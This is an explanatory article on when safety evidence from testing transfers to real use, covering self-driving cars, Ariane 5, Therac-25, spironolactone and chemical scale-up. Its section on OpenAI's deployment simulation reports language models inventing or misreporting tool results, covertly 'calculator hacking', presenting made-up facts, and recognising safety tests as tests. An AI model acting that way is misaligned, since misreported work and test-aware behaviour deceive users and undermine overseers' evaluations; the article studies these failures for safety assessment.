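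The decline doesn't happen if the assessor can justify some confidence that the product has no faults at all. Such confidence is conceivable for a simple reactor protection system but hardly for a self-driving car. With 70 percent confidence that there are no faults and the same 5 percent doubt, the guaranteed figure keeps rising but never passes 93 percent.

### From one city or season to another

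Zhao and colleagues apply the method to a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough to support the 95 percent claim there. The company wants to make the same claim in a second city, or for a new version of the car. If the assessor is certain that the change makes nothing worse, all the old miles count and the company needs no new ones. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, the company needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80 percent confidence it needs about 170 million more.

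That last figure is more than twice the requirement for the first city. The assessor's only reason to trust the car in the second city is the comparison with the first, and a 20 percent doubt about that comparison is too large to support a claim at 95 percent confidence. Only driving in the second city can reduce that doubt. Beyond a certain point, extra miles in the first city raise the requirement, because a very long clean record there suggests that the first city is unusually easy.

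*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a smaller case, in which the same car drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. Difficult situations, such as wet roads in the dark, make up 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer ones, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse. The other beliefs and the target match the worked example, with 80 percent confidence in 0.0001 for each season. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't show whether summer is worse.

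The exchange rate of eight to one, which may seem poor for two seasons in one city, depends on the 90 percent figure, and that figure is a judgement. The percentages of difficult situations support the figure but don't determine it, and a list of known difficulties may omit one that occurs mainly in summer. The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change, and the researchers leave software updates to later work.

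### "Proven in use" and "substantial equivalence"

Industry had rules for reusing evidence long before anyone did these calculations. Under a "proven in use" argument, an engineer accepts a component because it has already run for a long time elsewhere without dangerous failures. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, both allow such arguments. The argument is sound only if the component is essentially unchanged, the conditions of use are similar, and the records are good enough to have captured any failures.

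"Substantial equivalence" is the FDA's standard for clearing many medical devices. The manufacturer must show that a new device has the same intended use as one already legally on the market, and that any differences in technology raise no new kinds of safety question and leave the new device at least as safe and effective. This extends confidence in an old product to a new one, unlike a proven-in-use argument, which usually supports using an old component in a new product.

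Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that neither rule specifies how much the old evidence should count once new evidence arrives, so assessors tend to reuse all of it or none. Doubt also accumulates over repeated comparisons. If a manufacturer makes five changes, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of making the product no worse, the chance that none of the five made it worse is 59 percent.

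### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, with almost no change to the software. Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a function that did nothing useful after lift-off.

1. The function aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that controllers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", apparently reluctant to change software that worked.

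2. One variable in the function depended on horizontal speed. The software converted it into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, to limit the computer's workload. They believed that the three had physical limits or a wide safety margin, which on Ariane 4 this variable did.

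3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the number became too large and the backup unit shut itself down, as its specification required for any software error.

4. The active unit ran the same software and shut down within a tenth of a second. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several units fail together because they share a fault or meet the same event.

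5. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the rocket destroyed itself.

Ariane 4's trajectory could never produce such a large number, so its flights provided no evidence about this fault, however many of them succeeded. The engineers strongly believed that the new setting was no worse, but they hadn't compared the two settings on the variable that mattered.

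The comparison would have been easy to make. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992 they also decided to use software models instead of the real units in full-flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for this but saw "a definite risk" in treating use on Ariane 4 as validation. Either kind of test could have exposed the fault. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure by simulating the actual trajectory with the real software. The European Space Agency's response, *Ariane 501* (1996), promised to simulate real trajectories and use real equipment in tests wherever possible.

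### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed 11 of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. On both, the computer only added convenience to hardware that could run safely without it. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if something was wrong. For the Therac-25, AECL removed many of these and relied on software instead.

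The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-rays required a beam current about 100 times as strong, with a metal target and a filter in its path. On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The software had already started setting up the beam, which took about eight seconds. The part that controlled the beam's strength did not register the correction and left it at the X-ray level, while another part did and moved the turntable to the electron position. Based on later simulations, the patient probably received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, instead of the intended 180.

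The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, so the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription. The operator was used to harmless interruptions and pressed the key to continue, which fired the beam again. The patient died five months later.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and couldn't reproduce the error. The hospital put it back into service on April 7, and four days later the same thing happened to a second patient, who died on May 1. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the malfunction at will. Triggering it required fast typing, which came naturally only to a practiced operator. AECL's tests had presumably all used slower, easier inputs, and the dose display was a faulty pass/fail check, so this case had two of the problems on Salako and Zhao's list.

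The Therac-20 contained the same bug as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the Therac-20's fuses blew, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. According to Leveson and Turner, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the bug, and that protective circuits then kept the beam off. The blown fuses were a warning, but nobody had connected them with radiation doses. The Therac-20's clean injury record was therefore evidence about the software and the circuits together. Leveson and Turner conclude that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". AECL had carried the software over to the Therac-25 without the circuits that made the bug harmless.

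The Therac-25 also had a reassuring record of its own. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, and Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, estimates that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Hospitals couldn't combine their records properly because AECL told Tyler it knew of no other overdoses, when it must have known of at least one reported case.

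AECL's prior assumptions about safety were less reliable than its data. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had already reduced them, and gave without justification a probability of four in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode. After changing a switch in 1985, AECL announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as a reason they hadn't suspected an overdose when a patient developed burns.

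AECL eventually added hardware protection against software errors. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

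## Making the test resemble real use

AECL's tests of the Therac-25 apparently never included the fast typing of a practised operator. An assessor can look for such gaps by comparing how often each situation occurs in the tests with how often it occurs in use. This comparison requires an operational profile.

### Musa's operational profile

John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs, turned the operational profile into a practical method for testers. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he illustrates it with Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. The developers list the operations the system performs, such as forwarding a fax, and estimate how often each will occur. They divide the test cases in the same proportions, so fax forwarding, at 17 percent of operations, received 85 of the 500 test cases. In later tests, a program picks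 operations at random with these probabilities, so each test resembles a draw from the service's future use.

The rule of three depends on this random sampling. Ashmore points out that the number of tests passed supports a reliability figure only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use.

Suppose a program fails on one in a million routine inputs and on one in a thousand rare inputs. If 1 percent of real inputs are rare, the program fails about 11 times per million uses, and ten of those failures come from rare inputs. If only 0.1 percent of the test inputs are rare, it fails twice per million tests, so the tests understate the failure rate by a factor of 5.5.

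This can easily change a decision. A developer needs about 273,000 tests without a failure to claim, at 95 percent confidence, fewer than 11 failures per million uses. The program just misses that target, and it would have only a 5 percent chance of passing all the tests with realistic inputs, compared with 58 percent with the skewed inputs.

An assessor who knows how often each kind of input occurs in real use can weight the test results to match. Suppose rare inputs make up 1 percent of use, and testers try 10,000 of them and see ten failures. Rare inputs would then contribute about ten failures per million uses, whatever share of the tests they made up. Testing rare inputs more often than they occur also reduces the number of tests needed, because testers who drew inputs at random from real use would need about a million to meet 10,000 rare ones.

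*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) gives a formula for estimating the failure rate of a program that has passed every test. Each class of input adds p/(t + 2) to the estimate, where p is the class's share of use and t is the number of tests run on it. With 100,000 tests divided in proportion to use, the estimate for our program is 20 failures per million. If the testers run about 9,100 of the tests on rare inputs instead of 1,000, the estimate falls to 12 per million.

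Musa's own method also needs some correction. He tests critical operations more often than customers use them, and within an operation he picks input types with equal probability, even if customers use one type far more than another. Both choices help find faults, but the raw share of failed tests then no longer estimates the failure rate in real use.

The weights may be wrong. If rare inputs are actually 2 percent of use, our program fails 21 times per million. Musa thought developers could usually find good figures in records from an earlier release or in the business case for the product, and that even a profile with errors was far better than none. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013), however, describes the exact profile as difficult or impossible to know before release, and states that the best test plan for one profile can do badly under another.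 An assessor should therefore calculate the failure rate for several plausible profiles and see whether the decision changes.

### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

In medicine, the profile is largely which patients take a drug and how their doctors look after them. The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), published in 1999, tested spironolactone in people with severe heart failure and found that it cut the risk of death by 30 percent. The main worry was high potassium, which can stop the heart. Spironolactone raises potassium, as do the ACE inhibitors many of these patients also take. According to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, 14 patients on spironolactone (2 percent) had severely high potassium in the trial, compared with 10 (1 percent) on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

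Doctors quickly began to prescribe the drug more widely. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, examined the records of more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario, Canada. They looked at patients who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital for heart failure:

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
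|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for high potassium | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with high potassium | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated that Ontario had 560 more admissions (95 percent interval 285 to 754) and 73 more hospital deaths (27 to 120) in 2001 than expected from earlier trends. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, so the benefit seen in the trial did not show up.

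One likely reason is that many of the new patients could not have joined the trial. RALES excluded people with poor kidney function or high potassium. In a US study that *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites, prescriptions rose sevenfold after the trial, and 31 percent of the patients would have been excluded on those grounds.

Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, found a different result in Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 people. Among patients like those in the Ontario study, spironolactone use rose from 20 per 100 in early 1999 to 70 per 100 in late 2001, yet severely high potassium in outpatients fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100. Hospital admissions for high potassium stayed few. Wei and colleagues credited careful monitoring, and their figures fit that explanation. The number of patients on the drug doubled, but doctors kept measuring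 potassium about five times per patient every six months.

In a letter to the BMJ in June 2010, Thomas Hiemstra of the Cambridge Institute for Medical Research objected that the two studies were not comparable because the Scottish one included younger patients, used longer time intervals that could hide a rise, and made less allowance for other causes. He also noted that from 2004 the health service paid family doctors to do these blood tests, although that cannot explain the 2001 results. With so few admissions, the Scottish study probably could not have ruled out a moderate increase.

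Hiemstra's most important point was that 76 percent of the Scottish heart failure patients who developed severely high potassium had earlier had a creatinine reading above 220 micromoles per litre, a sign of poor kidney function. RALES had excluded patients at almost exactly that level. Both sides can be right, because RALES tested spironolactone in selected and monitored patients, and Ontario's doctors probably adopted the drug without enough selection or monitoring.

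### Cars with a backup driver

Road tests of self-driving cars often have a trained driver behind the wheel, a safeguard that the final product lacks. The driver takes over if a crash seems likely, so the crash record reflects the car and the driver together. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the car's performance from the driver's for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained drivers on board.

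For each takeover, the Waymo researchers simulated what the car's software would have done next, starting from the recorded position, speed and sensor data. They then checked whether the car's simulated path crossed anyone else's recorded path. If it did, they used a model of human reactions to estimate whether the other person would have braked or swerved in time. More than 99.9 percent of takeovers would have ended without contact.

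The few remaining cases still changed the results considerably. Over all the miles driven, including 65,000 with nobody at the wheel, Schwall and colleagues counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. None was likely to cause severe injuries, and some were as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. Five of those happened only in simulation, and one of the three actual crashes happened on the driverless miles. The cars therefore had two such crashes with backup drivers, and would have had about seven without them.

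The backup drivers also changed which kinds of crash appeared in the record. They could do little to prevent the car being hit from behind, and 14 of the 16 rear-end collisions actually happened. They prevented nearly all the collisions with crossing or turning vehicles, so only one of those 15 happened and the other 14 were simulated. On comparable city roads, crossing and turning collisions account for 24 percent of fatal crashes among human drivers, and rear-end collisions account for 5 percent. Anyone who looked only at the actual crashes would have concluded that the cars' main problem was being hit from behind.

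The simulated figures depend on assumptions about people. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the road at night. The researchers assumed that its driver was drunk or exhausted and would not have swerved, so they counted a crash at 29 miles per hour. Their model gives one reaction for each situation, although real people vary, and Waymo has not published the full model. The researchers simulated the software that was in the car at the time. This was an important precaution because Waymo's engineers had used these same incidents to improve later versions, so a newer version would have looked better than it really was.

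Driving without a backup driver removes the need for these assumptions, but at first it provides little data. The driverless cars had one crash in 65,000 miles, when another car hit a Waymo from behind. At the rate estimated for the software alone, the chance of at least one airbag crash over that distance was 7 percent, so this was either slightly bad luck or weak evidence that the estimate was too low. Victor, Kusano and colleagues later covered a million driverless miles in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, with no reported injuries and two collisions that would qualify for a national database of more serious crashes.

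### OpenAI's deployment simulation

An operational profile for a chatbot would have to cover topics, languages, ways of phrasing a question, and everything said earlier in the conversation. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) points out that many AI benchmarks collect hard tasks to expose weaknesses. Users therefore cannot tell from the scores how often the model will fail them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers 87 percent of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would get them 59 percent of the time. Phrasing can matter even more. In one experiment Zhao cites, changing only the format of the prompt, and not its meaning, moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to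 76 percentage points.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used real conversations as a sample of future ones instead of writing a profile. They took conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

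They used about 1.3 million conversations with four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out conversations from business customers, developers who use the models in their own software, and anyone who had attached a file, so the forecasts apply to only part of the models' use.

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent) and the usual tests in seven (54 percent). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the usual tests in 16.

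The usual tests made six errors in the 13 cases, three of them about extremist content. The difficult prompts produced no such content from any of the models, so the researchers could make no prediction and counted each case as an error. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in nine out of ten and the usual tests in seven, a much smaller advantage than it appears from the percentages.

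Predicting the actual rates proved harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, and for eight of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Some examples show how uneven the forecasts were:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
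|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive because it was within 5 percent even though the rate tripled. The largest error is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation understated the rate by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall when the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools available to the model. They had generated the replies with a different system from the one that serves customers, and say they have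 since fixed this.

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and they were not significantly better than either of the two alternatives. The figures above come from a second set, which the team made after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The second set predicted rates better than the usual tests did, by a margin that just reached statistical significance. However, the researchers had corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat this as confirmation.

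The simulation had a clearer advantage in how realistic it looked to the model. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of conversations from the usual tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and a similarly low share of simulated ones. Evaluation awareness should therefore distort the simulation's results less than it distorts results from the usual tests.

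Some limits would remain even with a perfect copy of the environment. The sample would probably miss very rare failures, and old conversations contain no examples of how people will use a new feature. The forecast and the later measurement also rely on the same automated checks, so misbehaviour that the checks miss would not show up as a forecasting error.

### When people use the chatbot

OpenAI's simulation keeps the user's messages fixed and examines one reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they counted the model's misbehaviour. Many products fail because of how people use them, which a test of the product alone will not show.

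Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford showed how large this effect can be in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The chatbots alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3 percent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent. People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task.

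The models had the knowledge, but it didn't reach the users. People left out important details when they described their situation, and they did not always pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated patients, the results did not predict how real people would do.

The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind the best available, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a more accurate model doesn't necessarily help people notice its remaining mistakes. Zhao describes research on several families of language models in which those trained to follow instructions were right more often, but also gave more plausible wrong answers instead of declining to answer. People overlooked some of these errors, especially on hard questions. Each test of a medical chatbot should therefore involve a person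 with a problem and measure what that person decides to do.

### Measuring the mismatch

The simplest measure is the share of real use that the test did not cover. For spironolactone in the US study, this was at least 31 percent of patients. If 2 percent of patients like those in the trial develop severely high potassium, and we suppose that 10 percent of the others do, the overall rate is 4.5 percent, more than twice the trial's figure. Reweighting the trial's results could not correct for this, because the trial included none of these other patients. The assessor has to find their rate from another source or assume the highest rate that seems plausible.

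When the test covers the situations, the assessor can find out whether errors come from the inputs or from the test environment. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 after its release. They ran the model in the simulation on real conversations people had had with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the environment. To measure the effect of the inputs, they compared those results with the simulation based on GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. An assessor can check for errors from the environment before a release by running the old product through the test and comparing the result with its known real failure rate.

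The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so one accurate forecast does not prove that the test is realistic. Inputs also change over time. OpenAI's rates for the typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest that sampling the most recent conversations would have worked better than sampling from a long period.

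A third check is whether a judge can tell the test from real use. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems would be dangerous, so another model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing. However, they had refined the simulator against this type of judge, so a different or more capable one might still tell the endings apart.

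Outsiders usually can't see a company's records, but they can make rough forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those made with OpenAI's own recent data. They were right 64 percent of the time about which of two models would misbehave more.

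## Scaling a chemical process from laboratory to plant

A chemist can test a process with the same ingredients, recipe and temperature as the future plant and still get a misleading result, because the flask is much smaller. Many industrial reactions release heat, and a small vessel loses heat far more easily than a large one. If a reaction releases heat faster than the cooling removes it, the mixture warms up, which speeds up the reaction and releases heat even faster. This feedback is called thermal runaway, and in a closed vessel it can raise the pressure until the vessel bursts.

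### Semenov's heat balance

In the late 1920s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out when cooling can no longer keep up. In a stirred vessel with a cooled wall, heat production and heat removal balance when

V × C × e^(−E/RT) = U × A × (T − Tc)

The left side is the heat from the reaction. V is the volume, C a constant for the mixture, T the temperature in kelvins, R the gas constant, and E the activation energy, which determines how sharply the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. The right side is the heat leaving through the wall. A is the wall's area, U is how much heat crosses each square metre for each degree of temperature difference, and Tc is the temperature of the coolant.

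Heat production grows roughly exponentially with temperature. With an activation energy of 100 kJ per mole, a common value, warming a reaction by 7 degrees from 77 °C doubles its heat production. Cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant.

If the cooling is strong enough, heat production equals heat removal at two temperatures. The lower one is stable, because a mixture slightly above it loses more heat than it produces and cools back. Above the higher one, production exceeds removal and the temperature runs away. Warmer coolant or less wall area brings the two temperatures closer until they meet at the critical point. Beyond that point, production exceeds removal at every temperature, and the mixture keeps heating until the reactants run out or the vessel bursts.

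At the critical point, a small rise in temperature increases heat generation and heat removal equally, which gives T − Tc = RT²/E. For the reaction above, this difference is about 10 degrees. A process that needs coolant at 20 °C to hold the mixture at 77 °C is therefore far outside the stable range, and depends on a control system that responds quickly to every disturbance.

Going from 1 litre to 10 cubic metres multiplies the volume by 10,000. If the shape stays the same, the vessel becomes about 21 times as wide, and each litre has about a twenty-first as much wall to cool it. To compensate by slowing the reaction, engineers would have to run it about 30 degrees cooler. They can also put cooling coils inside the vessel, or add one ingredient slowly so that little of it is unreacted at any time. But the laboratory work may not show them that they need to, because a flask can lose heat so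 easily that the chemist has to warm it.

### From calorimeter to criticality class

An assessor usually asks what would happen if the cooling failed at the worst moment. To find out, chemists start with calorimetry, the measurement of heat. They measure how much heat the intended reaction releases, then heat samples well beyond the planned temperature to look for other reactions, especially decomposition.

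The adiabatic temperature rise is how much a mixture would heat itself if no heat escaped. It equals the heat released divided by the mixture's heat capacity, so a reaction that releases 400 kJ/kg in a mixture with a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K) can heat the mixture by 200 K. The solvent makes a large difference. With the typical heat capacities in a safety lecture from Masaryk University (2020), the same 400 kJ/kg would heat water by 95 K and an organic solvent by 222 K.

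The process temperature plus this rise is the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR. If the process runs at 70 °C and nothing has reacted when the cooling fails, the MTSR is 270 °C. If operators add one ingredient slowly, so that only a tenth of the heat remains to be released at any moment, the MTSR is 90 °C.

The assessor also needs to know how soon a decomposition would take over. Purdue University gives a formula for the time to maximum rate, again assuming that no heat escapes:

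TMR = c × R × T² / (q × E)

Here c is the heat capacity and q is the heat each kilogram produces per second at the starting temperature T. TÜV SÜD Schweiz's award lecture *Thermal Process Safety* (2020) describes a decomposition that releases 500 kJ/kg in total, produces heat at 10 W/kg at 150 °C, and leads to a severe explosion in less than an hour. With a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K) and an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol, the formula gives 50 minutes.

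Starting from 102 °C, the same decomposition would take 24 hours. Assessors call this temperature TD24 and treat it as a limit, because a day is usually enough for staff to notice the problem and restore cooling. The formula assumes that the reaction's speed depends only on temperature, so the actual time can be much shorter if the products speed up the reaction.

Finally, the equipment has a maximum temperature for technical reasons, or MTT. In an open vessel this is the boiling point, since boiling carries heat away. In a closed one it is the temperature at which the pressure reaches its safe limit. The Swiss safety specialist Francis Stoessel sorted processes into five criticality classes by the order of these temperatures:

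| Class | Order, from coolest to hottest | If the cooling fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process, MTSR, MTT, TD24 | The mixture reaches neither the technical limit nor a dangerous decomposition |
| 2 | Process, MTSR, TD24, MTT | The same, but boiling won't prevent a decomposition if the mixture stays hot for too long |
| 3 | Process, MTT, MTSR, TD24 | The mixture reaches the technical limit but does not decompose |
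| 4 | Process, MTT, TD24, MTSR | Only boiling or pressure relief prevents a decomposition |
| 5 | Process, TD24, then MTSR and MTT in either order | The decomposition can start before the mixture reaches the technical limit |

Suppose the mixture in our example can decompose as in the lecture, and its solvent boils at 140 °C. With slow addition, the process is in class 2 because its MTSR of 90 °C is below the TD24 of 102 °C. If operators add everything at once, the same process is in class 5.

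TÜV SÜD Schweiz's *Criticality classes for physical operations* (2025) extends the method from planned reactions to operations in which nobody intends a reaction but a heating fault could start one.

### Why the onset temperature misleads

Chemists often describe a decomposition by its onset temperature, the temperature at which an instrument first detects heat from it. The reaction also happens at lower temperatures, more slowly, and the measured onset depends on how sensitive the instrument is and how fast it heats the sample. Schmidt, Gödde and colleagues (2022), in *Self-ignition Behaviour of Bulk Materials*, found that doubling the heating rate shifted the onset for one plastic by 5 to 10 degrees.

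The instrument's sensitivity can matter far more. An instrument that needs 10 watts per kilogram to register a signal would put the onset of the decomposition in our example at 150 °C. Schmidt and colleagues also used a microcalorimeter that can detect 0.01 watts per kilogram or less, which would register the same decomposition at 67 °C.

The same margin below the onset temperature therefore doesn't always give the same protection. ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* gives a general rule of staying at least 100 degrees below the onset. But two materials that both produce 10 watts per kilogram at 150 °C as they decompose can behave very differently when held at 50 °C with no way to lose heat. A runaway takes more than four months if the activation energy is 100 kJ per mole, and about three days if it is 50 kJ per mole. The margin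 is ample for an eight-hour process with either material, but it may not be for a large tank that stands full for a week.

The standard test for the temperature at which a vapour ignites without a spark has a similar weakness. Fouchier and Shepherd (2025) point out that it surrounds hot gas with a hot surface in a confined space, whereas many real hazards involve a hot surface in cold, open surroundings.

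### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a fuel additive called MCMT. In 2000 and 2001 one of its two owners, a chemist, made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. He told investigators that he never saw extreme heating, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The small reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling. T2 then built a plant around a second-hand reactor of 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres). If the two reactors had the same shape, the new one had about 21 times less wall area per litre.

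The first full-size batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly in the first of its three steps, so T2 added cooling to that step. The fifth batch had a runaway reaction, and the tenth also got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches instead of repeating one to find the cause. After the eleventh, it told investors that the plant had started up successfully. From batch 42, in July 2005, it made its batches a third larger, and the investigators found no record of any new analysis. A design consultant had said a formal hazard study was needed, but the investigators found no evidence that T2 did one.

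On December 19, 2007, T2 was making batch 175. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem. One of them, a chemical engineer, came to help and told an employee he thought there would be a fire. At 1:33 the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 640 kilograms of TNT. The explosion killed the owner and three employees and injured 32 people.

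The investigators concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The cooling water had a single supply with no immediate backup, and T2 ran the cooling system's parts until they failed. Without enough cooling, the intended reaction heated the mixture past about 199 °C, where the sodium in it began to react violently with the solvent, diglyme. Nobody at T2 had measured this second reaction, and the chemist's tests had never gone above 193 °C. Yet T2 ran the first step at about 177 °C, only 22 degrees below where the second reaction began. One of the patents T2 had used, from 1960, suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above that temperature.

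Even tests in a good calorimeter could have made the reaction look less dangerous than it was. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had the recipe tested in cells that, like a large reactor, lose little heat. When the cell was open to a larger chamber, evaporating solvent cooled the mixture and the pressure stayed below 7 bar. In sealed cells, which simulated a closed or undersized vent, the temperature rose at up to 1,300 degrees per minute and the cells burst.

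T2's reactor had a disk that would burst at 28 bar to relieve the pressure, but the owner had sized it for normal operation. At that setting, a disk of any size would probably have been useless once the second reaction began. The investigators calculated that a disk set at about 5 bar would probably have let the mixture boil off its heat during the first reaction. T2's process was class 5 in Stoessel's terms, and the lower setting would have moved it towards class 4. The 100-degree rule would also have helped, because it would have kept the reactor below about 100 °C.

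The 133 larger batches that T2 completed before the explosion were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the rule of three, they support an upper bound of 2.3 percent on the chance of an explosion per batch. At three batches a week, that could still mean an explosion every 15 weeks on average. And batches made while the cooling worked gave no evidence about what would happen if it failed.

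Other companies had made similar mistakes. In 2004 MFG Chemical, in Georgia, went from three batches in a 30-gallon reactor to a full batch in a 4,000-gallon one, using a different recipe. Its laboratory tests, designed to improve yield and cut costs, hadn't revealed a further reaction that released a great deal of heat. The reaction in the first full batch ran out of control and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital.

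### The UN self-heating test

Scaling up is safer when a known rule connects the small sample to the large one. Some powders and granules react slowly with air and can heat up until they catch fire. Shippers can't store a large pile of every such material for months to see whether it ignites, so they use test N.4 from the United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2019). A technician fills a wire mesh cube, 10 centimetres on each side, with the material and keeps it in an oven at 140 °C for 24 hours. If the sample neither ignites nor gets 60 degrees hotter than the oven, the material doesn't count as self-heating. The criteria are based on charcoal that ignites by itself at 50 °C in a cube of 27 cubic metres.

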